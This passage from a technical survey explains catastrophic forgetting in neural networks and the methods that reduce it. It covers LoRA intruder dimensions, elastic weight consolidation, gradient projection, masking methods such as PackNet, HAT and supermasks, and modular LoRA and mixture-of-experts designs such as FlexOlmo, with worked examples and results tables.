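After fine-tuning on one task, LoRA generally caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, even when both reached the same accuracy. But models with more intruder dimensions forgot more. The rank correlation between the number of intruder dimensions and the loss on text like the model's original training data was 0.97 in RoBERTa-base and 0.59 in Llama 2 7B. The number of intruder dimensions was not significantly related to accuracy on the new task. High learning rates produced more intruder dimensions, and with some settings LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

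To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on mathematics, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. In RoBERTa fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, reducing them to 70% also removed a third of the forgetting, with no loss of accuracy. Weakening original parts of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the benefit didn't come from shrinking the weights in general. Palit and colleagues had earlier restored old facts with a similar edit, but their model lost some of what it had just learned.

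Intruders become a bigger problem over a series of tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, permanently adding each task's LoRA update to the weights before starting the next. Each task added its own intruders. LoRA now forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning at every rank they tried, and the lowest ranks did worst. They trained a new output head for every task before each test, so the forgetting wasn't caused by a misaligned head; the representations had become less useful for the old tasks. They advise keeping a separate set of LoRA matrices for each task instead of merging the updates.

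## Can the weights that old tasks need be protected?

A network usually depends on some weights more than others, so training on a new task could keep the important weights near their old values and let the rest change. Methods that do this greatly reduce forgetting in small networks that are given the task's identity, but they fail almost completely when a network has to choose among all the classes it has seen. Methods that protect directions of change instead of single weights often do better, though every form of protection leaves less capacity for new learning.

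### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived elastic weight consolidation (EWC) from probability theory. They treated training as a search for the most probable weights θ given the data. If the data for tasks A and B are independent, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | A and B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B).

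The first term on the right is the loss on task B with its sign reversed, and the last term doesn't depend on the weights. Everything the network learned from task A is therefore in the middle term, which gives the probability of each setting of the weights after task A.

Nobody can calculate that term exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues replaced it with a Gaussian, or bell curve, for each weight. The curve peaks at θ*ᵢ, the weight's value at the end of task A, and it is narrow if small changes to the weight would harm the old answers. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a constant minus a squared distance, so finding the most probable weights means minimising

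L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back towards its old value. λ sets the overall strength, and Fᵢ sets the stiffness of each spring.

Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight alters the probabilities that the network gives to its answers:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)².

The average is over the old inputs x and, for each input, answers y drawn from the network's own probabilities. Near a minimum of the loss, Fᵢ matches the loss's second derivative, which measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the weight moves.

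Suppose task A's loss is ½[10(w₁ − 1)² + 0.1(w₂ − 1)²], so training on it ends at (1, 1). F is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, so the loss curves 100 times as sharply for the first. Task B's loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 4)², which is zero wherever the weights add up to 4. The table compares four ways of training on task B from (1, 1).

| Training on task B | Final weights | Loss on A | Loss on B |
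|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (2, 2) | 5.05 | 0 |
| Equal penalty on both weights (F = 5.05 for each) | (1.28, 1.28) | 0.41 | 1.03 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | (1.018, 2.80) | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| EWC, λ = 10 | (1.010, 1.995) | 0.05 | 0.50 |

With λ = 1, EWC moves the first weight by 0.018 and the second by 1.80, because changing the second weight can provide most of what task B needs with little harm to task A. Penalizing both weights equally, with the same average strength, gives worse results on both tasks. Raising λ to 10 protects task A better but leaves task B half learned.

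Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in a network that learned several shuffled-digit tasks in turn. Ordinary training erased what the network had learned of the first task. An equal penalty on every weight preserved more of it but prevented the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned a series of such tasks with only a modest rise in errors.

They also compared the tasks' Fisher values to see whether the tasks depended on the same weights. When two shufflings were very different, the tasks relied on largely separate weights in the early layers. They shared weights near the output because both tasks sorted images into the same ten digits.

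EWC was less successful on Atari video games. One network practised ten games in turn, with each game scored from 0 for random play to a maximum of 1 for human-level play. With ordinary training, the total over the ten games stayed below 1. EWC let the network learn several games, though it did not match using a separate network for each game. The network also had other help, including replay of recent experience and a few weights reserved for each game.

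### Adding up importance during training

EWC estimates importance once, after training on a task. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, instead add it up as the network learns. When a weight moves by a small amount Δθ, the loss changes by about g·Δθ, where g is the slope of the loss for that weight. Adding up −g·Δθ over the whole of training gives ω, the weight's share of the total fall in the loss. The weight's importance is

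Ω = ω / (D² + ξ),

where D is the distance between its starting and final values, and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is c Σ Ωᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)², where c sets its strength.

If training on task A in the example starts from (0, 0), moving the first weight to 1 lowers the loss by 5, and moving the second lowers it by 0.05. Each weight moves a distance of 1, so (ignoring ξ) their importances are 5 and 0.05. With c = 1, the penalty then equals EWC's with λ = 1. In real networks, the two methods' importance measures only correlate, and the noise from training on small batches usually inflates ω. On shuffled digits, synaptic intelligence and EWC performed about equally well.

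Zenke and colleagues also compared ω across tasks. In the second hidden layer, ordinary training made the same weights important for many tasks, while with the penalty, the important weights were largely different for each task. This finding and the sharing that Kirkpatrick and colleagues found near the output can both be true, because a new task can depend heavily on old weights that it never changed. Fisher information, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues used, picks out the weights the finished task depends on, while ω picks out those that changed to learn it.

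### When the network must choose among all classes

Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, tested EWC and synaptic intelligence on five tasks of two digits each. When the network was told which task it was doing, EWC raised average accuracy from 87.2% to 98.6%, close to the 99.7% from training on all the data. When the network only had to say whether a digit was the first or second of its pair, without knowing the pair, EWC raised accuracy from 59.2% to just 64.0%. When it had to name the digit, accuracy was about 20% with either method, the same as with no protection. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) reports similar accuracy for naming the digit, with 19.8% for EWC and 19.7% for synaptic intelligence.

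Part of the problem is that the network never had to compare digits from different pairs, so its old weights contain no such comparison to protect. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* partly supports this explanation. In a harder version of the shuffled-digit test, the network had to identify both the digit and the shuffling. EWC scored 26% when training covered only the output units for classes seen so far, and 92% when it also covered the units for all future classes from the start. The network could then learn from early tasks to keep the unused outputs low, and the penalty could preserve what it had learned. But the same change made no difference when the tasks were pairs of digits.

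### Weights that work together

EWC also treats the importance of each weight as independent of the other weights. In the two-weight network, the setting (0, 2) satisfies both task A and the harmful task. But EWC penalises any change to the second weight, even one that would compensate for a change to the first. With λ = 1, training from (1, 1) ends at (0.5, 1), where the network outputs 1.5 instead of 2 on task A and 0.5 instead of 0 on the harmful task. A different λ would only shift the error from one task to the other.

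The full Fisher information is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. In this example all four entries are 1, and the penalty becomes ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². This penalty allows changes that cancel out, so training reaches (0, 2). But the full matrix for a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight.

*Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations* (2021) tests a weight penalty based on a compressed record of how the weights jointly affect the outputs. The network learned digits in pairs and had to choose among all the digits seen so far. EWC failed at this, but the new penalty performed almost as well as training on all the data. So a weight penalty can work in this setting, at least in a simple network. The network tested had random, fixed features, which make the effect of each weight far easier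 to predict than in a deep network.

In some networks, protecting a single direction may be enough. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that the Fisher matrix of a diffusion model, a common kind of image generator, is close to having only one important direction, and that finding it takes no extra computation. The matrix in the two-weight example also has only one such direction, (1, 1).

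### Different ways to compute Fisher information

EWC's results also depend on how the Fisher information is computed, which papers rarely describe. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) compared five ways of computing it on CIFAR-10, split into five two-class tasks, each with its own output head. The table shows the average accuracy over 30 runs, using the best λ for each version.

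| Version of the Fisher calculation | Accuracy (%) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible answer, all old examples | 84.9 | 972 |
| Every possible answer, 500 old examples | 84.6 | 668 |
| One answer drawn from the network's probabilities | 83.8 | 817 |
| Correct answer only | 83.3 | 817 |
| Correct answer only, gradients added up within batches | 83.4 | 667 |
| No EWC | 69.5 | 627 |

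The version in the fifth row is probably the most common, because popular software libraries use it. It adds up the gradients of many examples before squaring them, which can make an important weight look unimportant. If a weight's gradients on two examples are 1 and −1, the average of their squares is 1, but the square of their sum is 0.

With the best λ, every version recovered most of the lost accuracy. But on handwritten digits, the best λ was orders of magnitude larger for the fifth version than for the exact calculation, so a researcher who copies λ from another paper may apply far too much or too little protection. The formula also varies between papers. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) uses a strength of 0.5 for its EWC baseline but leaves out the factor of ½, which is equivalent to λ = 1 in Kirkpatrick and colleagues' formula.

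Using only the correct answer also makes the Fisher estimate too small when a network has learned its task well. Suppose a classifier with one weight w gives the correct answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Its exact Fisher information is p(1 − p), or 0.09 when p = 0.9. The estimate from only the correct answer is (1 − p)², or 0.01. If a network gives every correct answer with certainty, the estimate is zero and EWC doesn't protect any of its weights.

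Even when the Fisher information is exact, it describes only the effect of small changes to a weight. At p = 0.99, w is about 4.6 and the Fisher information is about 0.01, which suggests that the weight hardly matters. If later training moves w to −4.6, the Gaussian approximation predicts a rise in loss of 0.42, but the loss rises by 4.6.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found signs of the same overconfidence in a network trained on a single Atari game. Random noise added to its weights did less harm when concentrated on weights with low Fisher information, so the measure does reflect a weight's importance. But noise confined to weights that appeared to have no effect did just as much harm as the noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights.

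Two papers try to correct the importance estimates. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) attributes some of EWC's poor results to vanishing gradients and reverses the network's output scores when estimating importance. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) instead derives a penalty from the behaviour that new training should leave unchanged. Wiest's variants matched or beat EWC on tasks including image classification, language and forecasting, and they outperformed Liu and Chang's correction.

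### Protecting directions

Another approach is to let any weight change, but only in combinations that leave the old answers alone. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, store a direction v for each of a few hundred old examples. It is the gradient of the network's output for the correct answer, taken over all the weights. A small step at right angles to v leaves that output almost unchanged. Before each step on the new task, the method removes the part of the new gradient g that lies along the stored directions:

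g′ = g − Σ [(g·vᵢ) / (vᵢ·vᵢ)] vᵢ.

This formula requires the stored directions to be at right angles to one another, so the method first subtracts any overlap between them.

In the two-weight network, task A's direction is (1, 1). The harmful task's gradient at the weights (1, 1) is (1, 0), and its component along task A's direction is (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting this component leaves (0.5, −0.5), so each step lowers the first weight and raises the second by the same amount. Training reaches (0, 2), where the network gets both tasks right.

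Farajtabar and colleagues trained a small network on five shuffled-digit tasks. Its final accuracy on the first task was 60.6% with ordinary training, 64.5% with EWC and 79.5% with orthogonal gradient descent, which stores gradients from old tasks. A method that stored 200 old examples instead reached 85.5%. Each stored gradient has as many numbers as the network has weights, so storing them is impractical for large models. The gradients are also accurate only near the old weights, so orthogonal gradient descent needs a low learning rate.

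Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, reduced the storage by using the fact that gradient descent changes a layer's weights only along the directions of the layer's inputs. After each task, the method finds the few directions that account for most of the old inputs and stores them as the columns of a matrix M. It then replaces each later gradient G for that layer with

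G′ = G − G·M·Mᵀ.

The layer's output does not change for an old input that lies within the stored directions. Some methods for editing individual facts in language models use a similar projection.

On shuffled digits, gradient projection memory needed about 400 times less memory than orthogonal gradient descent. On ten tasks from CIFAR-100 with separate output heads, it averaged 72.5% accuracy with no measurable forgetting, compared with 68.8% for EWC and 79.6% for training on all tasks together. EWC lost only about two points to forgetting on average, so roughly half of the gap between it and gradient projection memory came from learning the tasks less well. When the network had to choose among all classes, though, a replay method did better than gradient projection.

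Comparisons between these methods depend on the details of training. In Farajtabar and colleagues' results on five shuffled-digit tasks, accuracy averages 88% for orthogonal gradient descent and 81% for EWC. Saha and colleagues used a network of the same size on ten such tasks, and EWC did better, with 90% against 83% for orthogonal gradient descent. EWC should be less accurate after ten tasks than after five, so its settings probably differed between the two studies.

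### The cost to new learning

Protection usually makes new tasks harder to learn. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the EWC work in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They found that EWC led to much less forgetting on shuffled and rotated digits but slightly worse learning of new tasks. The difficulty grows with the number of tasks, because each one adds its own penalties for changing weights or its own protected directions.

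Gradient projection makes it easy to measure how much capacity protection uses up. After Saha and colleagues' network had learned five very different image datasets, 78% of the possible directions of change were blocked. Learning ten tasks from CIFAR-100, which are more closely related, blocked only about 55%, since related tasks can share directions. Once no directions are left, the protected layers can't learn anything new. Storing fewer directions leaves more room for new tasks but allows more forgetting.

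Penalties that protect old weights may restrict a network more than necessary. In *Keep Moving*, Anthes and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and then on ten tasks from CIFAR-100. As they strengthened the penalties of EWC and synaptic intelligence, the network's activity for the old pictures changed less, both in the directions that the first output head reads and in those it ignores. The network kept more of the first task but learned the last one less well. Replaying old examples achieved high accuracy on the first task without impairing learning of the last one.

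They then controlled the two kinds of movement separately in a small linear network that learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. Blocking only the changes that would alter the old output head's output preserved the first task just as well as freezing the whole hidden layer did, and the network still learned the second task as well as it did without protection. Blocking other changes as well slowed learning of the second task without protecting the first any further.

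Deep networks are harder to protect this way, because a change in one layer affects all the later ones. Anthes and colleagues estimated the relevant directions in every layer from the old task's loss gradients and updated the estimates often. In an image classifier, this preserved performance on the first task almost completely, with only a slight loss of plasticity, and did better than EWC on both counts. But the method needs the old data while training on the new task, so they propose it mainly as a tool for analysis. It also protects only the network's existing outputs on the old task, so features that the old head ignores can still disappear, even if they would have helped with a later task.

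### Protection in language models

In language models, LoRA offers a cheaper way to separate directions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, give each task its own LoRA matrices and freeze those from earlier tasks. If task t changes a weight matrix by BₜAₜ, the columns of Bₜ are the output directions that the change can affect. The method, called O-LoRA, adds a penalty,

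‖BᵢᵀBₜ‖²,

for every earlier task i, which pushes the new output directions towards right angles with the old ones. A layer with 1,000 outputs has room for 125 such updates of rank 8, so space runs out slowly.

Wang and colleagues tested O-LoRA by training T5-large, a language model, on sequences of text-classification tasks. The table shows the average accuracy in percent at the end of training.

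| Training | Standard benchmark | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One set of LoRA matrices for all tasks | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| EWC | 50.3 | 45.1 |
| New LoRA matrices for each task | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| New LoRA matrices at right angles (O-LoRA) | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| All tasks together | 80.0 | 76.5 |

Using new matrices for each task accounts for most of the improvement over a single set, and keeping the matrices at right angles adds 8 to 9 points. The model was not given a task label during testing, but each prompt contained instructions and a list of possible answers, which would usually have identified the task. The test was therefore easier than choosing among all the classes seen so far.

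O-LoRA also protected some general knowledge. Wang and colleagues first trained LLaMA-7B to follow instructions, then trained it on the standard benchmark. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 37.5% to 23.3% with ordinary LoRA but only to 33.6% with O-LoRA.

O-LoRA gives a weaker guarantee than gradient projection. Gradient projection prevents a new update from changing the network's response to old inputs, while O-LoRA only ensures that the new update affects different outputs from earlier updates. If the old update changed unit 1 and the new one changes unit 2, an old input can still activate the new update and change unit 2, which later layers may depend on. Wang and colleagues assume that the old LoRA matrices capture the directions that matter for the old task, but the old task also depends on the original weights.

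EWC barely reduced forgetting in the 2025 experiment with invented biographies, even though the model still stored most of the facts. A result from Shenfeld and colleagues suggests one reason. In the small image classifier they studied, the size of the weight changes, scaled by each weight's importance, poorly predicted how much the classifier forgot. A penalty on weight changes can therefore restrict many harmless changes and still allow the few that stop a model from using information it still stores.

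## What happens when each task gets its own part of the network?

Penalties and projections limit how far new training can move the weights that old tasks depend on. A stricter approach gives each task a part of the network that later training never changes, and uses only that part when that task comes up again. The calculation is the same as before, so the network can't forget the task. But the system needs room for every new task and a way to identify the current task.

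### A new column for every task

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, made room by adding a complete new network, called a column, for each task and freezing the earlier ones. Layer i of column k computes

hᵢ(k) = f(Wᵢ(k)·hᵢ₋₁(k) + Σⱼ Uᵢ(k, j)·hᵢ₋₁(j)),

where the sum covers every earlier column j. W holds the column's own weights, and U holds lateral connections that read features from the earlier columns. These connections run only from old columns to new ones, so nothing a new column does can reach an old one.

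This design makes the network large. If every W and U is one block of weights, column k needs k blocks per layer, so ten tasks need 55 blocks per layer, compared with 10 for ten separate networks. The extra blocks allow transfer, since a new column can use old features without damaging them. On altered versions of the video game Pong, two-column networks averaged 209% of the score of a network trained from scratch, compared with 181% for ordinary fine-tuning. On a varied set of Atari games, two-column networks and fine-tuning were about equal, though four-column networks did slightly better.

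*LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) revives the design but replaces each lateral block with two thin matrices, as in LoRA. For layers of 256 units and a rank of 8, this reduces a block from 65,536 weights to 4,096. A trained gate can also shut off an earlier column that doesn't help. The number of connections still grows with the square of the number of tasks.

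### Packing tasks into spare weights

*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) fits new tasks into a network without enlarging it. After training on a task, it prunes the network by setting the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. It then retrains the remaining weights to recover the lost accuracy, and freezes them. It trains the pruned weights on the next task and repeats the cycle. The table tracks the available weights, in millions, in a VGG-16 network that first learned ImageNet.

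| Task | Free before training | Frozen for this task | Still free |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then 50% pruned | 134 | 67 | 67 |
| Second task, then 75% pruned | 67 | 16.75 | 50.25 |
| Third task, then 75% pruned | 50.25 | 12.6 | 37.7 |

At this rate, the tenth task after ImageNet would start with about 5 million free weights and keep 1.3 million. Even among the first three tasks added, a task did worse the later it was added. The error rate on recognising car models was 16.0% when cars were added first, 18.3% when they were second and 19.9% when they were third. A separate network for cars had an error rate of 14.0%. Mallya and Lazebnik suggest adding the hardest or least related task first.

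Each task uses its own weights and those of all earlier tasks, so the system only has to record which task each weight belongs to. With four tasks, that takes two bits per weight. The network and these records, called masks, took 595 MB, compared with 2,173 MB for four separate networks.

To run an old task, the system switches off every weight added since. ImageNet error rose from 28.4% to 29.3% in the initial pruning, then stayed the same however many tasks followed. Switching off the later weights also prevents backward transfer, in which learning a new task improves performance on an old one.

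Pruning may also free weights other than the ones the next task needs to change. Suppose the two-weight network learns task A, then PackNet prunes the second weight and retrains the first to 2. PackNet always reuses the frozen weights, so the output for the harmful task's input, (1, 0), is 2 instead of 0, whatever value the free weight takes. If PackNet had pruned the first weight instead, the network could have learned both tasks.

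### Letting the network choose its units

PackNet's user sets the pruning rate in advance. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, let training decide how much of the network each task needs. Their method, HAT, multiplies each unit's output by a mask value

a = σ(s·e),

where e is a trainable number for that unit and task, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The factor s grows during each pass through the data, which pushes a towards 0 or 1. On later tasks, the gradient g for the weight from unit j to unit i becomes

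g′ = [1 − min(aᵢ, aⱼ)]·g,

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the highest values that any earlier task gave the two units.

This method freezes a weight only if earlier tasks used the units at both ends, which is enough to protect those tasks. A new task may change the weight from an unused unit into a used one, but the old task's mask sets the unused unit's output to zero, so the change doesn't affect the old task's output. This guarantee requires masks that are fully on or off. If the mask values for the two units are 1 and 0.9, a tenth of the gradient still reaches the weight between them.

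HAT also adds a penalty for each unit a task switches on, unless an earlier task already uses that unit. This saves capacity and encourages reuse.

Serrà and colleagues tested HAT against other methods on eight image datasets in random order, giving each method 7.1 million weights. Their "forgetting ratio" is 0 when a method does as well as training on all the tasks together, and −1 when it does no better than guessing. HAT scored −0.06, progressive networks −0.11, EWC −0.25 and ordinary training −0.66. Progressive networks never forget, so their −0.11 must come from learning the tasks less well. They had to divide the weights equally among eight columns, although the tasks needed very different amounts. When HAT compressed networks trained on single datasets, handwritten digits needed 1.2% of the weights, while CIFAR-100 needed 21.4% and still lost 3.6 points of accuracy.

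HAT can still run out of units. *AdaHAT* (2026) reports that such methods get drastically worse once a long sequence of tasks has used up the network. It allows small, controlled changes to old weights, which makes room for new tasks but gives up the strict guarantee against forgetting.

### Masks over weights that never change

*Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) avoided the shortage by not training the weights. Every weight keeps its random starting value, and training only selects which connections each task uses. A large random network contains so many possible selections that some perform the task well. To find one, the method gives each connection a score, keeps the highest-scoring connections and adjusts the scores by gradient descent.

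Any number of tasks can use the same connection, because none of them changes it. Each new task adds only one mask to storage. The system doesn't need to store the weights, since a single random seed can regenerate them. The table shows results on ImageNet, split into 100 tasks of ten classes, when the system is given the task's identity. BatchE trains a network on the first task and learns a simple rescaling of its weights for each later task.

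| Method | Accuracy (%) | Storage (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 92.6 | 10,223 |
| Supermasks, largest version | 89.6 | 195 |
| Supermasks, smallest version | 86.4 | 66 |
| BatchE | 81.5 | 125 |

So three points of accuracy bought a fiftyfold saving in storage.

### What related tasks share

Because these methods keep old parts intact, researchers can see which of them a network reuses for a new task. Rusu and colleagues measured how sensitive a network's decisions were to each column's activity. When a network that had learned Pong moved on to a mirror-image version, it reused both layers of visual features but had to relearn most of the layer that turned positions into moves. For a zoomed version, it reused the first visual layer and learned new features in the second. For all these versions, the network relied on the same filter in the first layer, which could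 pick out both the ball and the paddle.

In the Atari games, transfer was best when the new column added some visual features of its own to the old ones, and worst when it depended entirely on the old ones. Rusu and colleagues suggest that ready-made features may lead the network quickly to a mediocre strategy. They also found that each further column contributed less, which meant that much of the added capacity was wasted.

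Mallya and Lazebnik's pruning tests also suggest heavy reuse. When a task was the first one added to the ImageNet network, its new weights could be pruned to 5% of the network with little loss of accuracy. The error on car models rose from 15.8% to 17.8%. But new weights were needed in the lower layers too, since training only a new output layer left the error at 56.4%.

With supermasks, how much tasks shared weights depended on where the search for each new mask began. On 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, starting each new mask from the average of the earlier ones raised accuracy from 89.6% to 91.7%, matching the accuracy of separate networks. Csordás and colleagues had similarly found that tasks shared weights when the search initially favored weights that earlier tasks used.

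### Working out which task it is

Everything so far assumes that the system applies the right mask. In class-incremental learning nobody tells it which one that is, and the chance of a correct answer is roughly

P(right task) × P(right class, given the right task).

A network can perform poorly without having forgotten anything. If it classifies 95% of pictures correctly with the right mask but selects that mask only 60% of the time, its accuracy is 57%.

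Wortsman and colleagues infer the task from how confident the network's output is. The right mask should give an output with low entropy, −Σ p·ln p. If the right mask gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. A wrong mask that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.67, so the system picks the right one. Because trying thousands of masks one by one would be slow, the system blends them all equally and uses one gradient calculation to find the mask whose share, if increased, would lower the entropy fastest.

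After learning 2,500 different shufflings of digit images, the system identified both the shuffling and the digit from a single image with 93.5% accuracy, about one percentage point below the accuracy of separate networks. A version of EWC had reached 34% after ten shufflings.

But shuffled digits are an easy case, because the shuffling can be identified from the pixels. When the tasks were digits rotated in steps of 10 degrees, Wortsman and colleagues used 128 images from the same task to identify it. The method also needed spare outputs that corresponded to no class. Training pushes these towards zero, and they tend to stay low only under the right mask. In one network that had learned 250 shufflings, accuracy was 96% with 200 outputs and 57% with 25.

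The system can also choose the wrong mask when that mask makes the network confident. If the wrong mask in the example gave probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, its entropy would be 0.06 and the system would choose it. Wortsman and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence makes their method fail on harder and less uniform problems. Even on shuffled digits, BatchE's accuracy fell from about 92% when it inferred the task from 128 images to between 56% and 66% when it had only one.

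A more direct remedy is to train each task's sub-network to recognise inputs that don't belong to it. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) adds this kind of detector to supermasks, and *A Multi-Head Model for Continual Learning via Out-of-Distribution Replay* (2022) adds one to HAT's masks. With the detector, neither method needs a task label.

Sometimes it's impossible to identify the task from the input. Serrà and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to tell birds from dogs, then brown animals from black ones, using the same pictures. A photograph of a brown dog fits both tasks, so no detector can determine from the photograph which one is intended.

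### One adapter per task

The natural way to separate tasks in a language model is to give each one its own set of LoRA matrices, often called an adapter. Keeping the adapters apart avoids the interference that Shuttleworth and colleagues saw when they merged successive updates, but it requires a way to select the right adapter.

A trained selector can itself forget. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) makes this objection to an earlier design with a trained gate for each task, which needed its own protection against later training. Its alternative has no trainable weights. After each task, it fits a set of bell curves to the embeddings of the training texts, which are lists of numbers that represent their content. For a new text x, adapter j then gets the weight

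pⱼ(x) / Σᵢ pᵢ(x),

where pⱼ(x) is how probable the text is under task j's curves (treating all tasks as equally common beforehand). If two tasks give 0.6 and 0.2, their adapters get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Learning another task adds a new set of curves but doesn't alter the old ones.

The adapters are also tiny. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, ordinary LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers. *Latent-LoRA* trains only a square matrix of 64 numbers, placed between fixed directions taken from the original weights.

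*The Geometry Is the Memory* (2026) selects adapters for image tasks in a similar way but combines the three most likely ones, so the right adapter can still contribute if it ranks second or third. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) deals with libraries of adapters whose training data is unavailable. It matches each query first to a task and then to adapters.

### Experts trained apart and joined later

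Larger parts of a network can hold whole subjects. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a mixture-of-experts model from experts that different organisations could train without sharing their data. Every expert starts from the same public model, which has seven billion weights. Each organisation copies the model's feedforward networks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time, and trains the copy on its own data. During this training, the public feedforward networks stay in the model beside the copy, and both they and the attention layers are frozen. The new expert therefore learns to work with the public one, and so indirectly with experts it was not trained with.

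The router is also built from separately trained parts. It scores expert i for a token by the dot product rᵢ·x, where x is the token's activity and rᵢ is a list of numbers belonging to that expert. Each organisation trains only its own list, and the lists are stacked when the experts are joined. Two private experts are never trained against each other, much as a class-incremental network is never trained to tell a 1 from a 2. To compensate, Shi and colleagues lower every private expert's score by a constant, so that the router chooses it over the public expert only when its original score is clearly higher. They can also retrain the router briefly on public texts that resemble the private data.

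The table compares the joined model, which has eight experts and uses four per token, with the public model after ordinary continued training on one kind of data. Higher scores are better.

| Model | General multiple choice | Mathematics | Code | News writing | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 68.7 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 | 42.4 |
| Trained further on mathematics | 62.5 | 53.1 | 15.8 | 42.6 | 41.8 |
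| Trained further on code | 40.5 | 6.0 | 21.0 | 45.1 | 30.7 |
| Joined experts | 69.2 | 52.1 | 18.6 | 78.2 | 51.3 |
| Joined experts, router retrained | 70.8 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 | 52.4 |

The public model's score on general questions fell 28 points after training on code, and the joined model avoided that drop. In a smaller test with four experts, the full method averaged 46.7 and a version without the coordinated training averaged 38.8, so freezing and joining separate parts was not enough to match the full method.

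FlexOlmo's guarantee is weaker than a mask's. The old experts don't change, but the router can send a new expert tokens that would have gone to them, so adding it can alter the answers to old questions. Retraining the router lowered the joined model's mathematics score by 3.6 points. Mixing old and new experts also allows old abilities to improve, which PackNet's masks rule out, and the joined model scored slightly higher than the public model on general questions.

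Mixing experts also reduces the harm from routing errors. Shi and colleagues had a language model read each question and send it to a single specialist. In the four-expert test, the mathematics specialist scored 50.4 on mathematics, but the system scored only 21.5 with one model as the selector and 41.5 with another. In FlexOlmo, mathematical text tended to activate the mathematics expert, but the public expert was also active, and the combination varied from layer to layer. Removing the news expert made news writing worse and barely affected unrelated tests.

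In *Train separately, merge together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the recipe to the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. They trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, and the joined model averaged 49.1 over seven kinds of test. Retraining one model on everything gave 47.8, or 50.5 with an extra stage of training on specialised text before fine-tuning. Updating one expert takes much less computation than retraining on everything. However, this version also trains some of the shared weights and averages them when it joins the experts, so the old parts no longer stay strictly intact.

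A Danish project has based its own modular architecture on FlexOlmo, according to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026). Ai2's *EMO* (2026) instead lets the modules emerge during a model's initial training.

### When the router has to stop learning

*Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when the experts and the router keep learning together. In its model, each round brings one task from a fixed pool, and the router sends it to the expert with the highest score plus a little random noise. That expert, a linear model, changes just enough to fit the new data. Training pushes the router to spread tasks evenly across experts and to choose experts that need little change.

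If there are enough experts, each specializes in one task after an exploration period, and from then on no expert has to change. Forgetting, averaged over all past rounds, then shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. If exploration takes 100 rounds, the average after 1,000 rounds is about a tenth of what it was at the end of exploration. Adding more experts than needed only prolongs the exploration. If there are fewer experts than tasks, each expert learns a group of similar tasks, and a little forgetting remains within each group.

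The surprising result is that the router has to stop learning. Li and colleagues express the sizes involved as powers of σ, which measures how much the tasks differ. For σ = 0.01, and ignoring constant factors:

- The noise in the router's choice is about 0.003.
- Once the experts have specialised, the scores of experts for different tasks differ by about 0.03, so the router chooses correctly.
- If the router keeps training for about ten times as many rounds, the difference falls to about 0.0003. The noise then decides, and tasks go to the wrong experts, which overwrite what they had learned.

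The balancing term, which spreads work evenly across the experts, is probably the cause. Once the experts stop changing, the reward for choosing a stable expert no longer favors one over another, but the balancing term still pushes their scores together.

In simulations with six tasks, forgetting fell almost to zero when the router stopped training but fluctuated widely when the router kept training. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in deep networks on tasks made from CIFAR-10.

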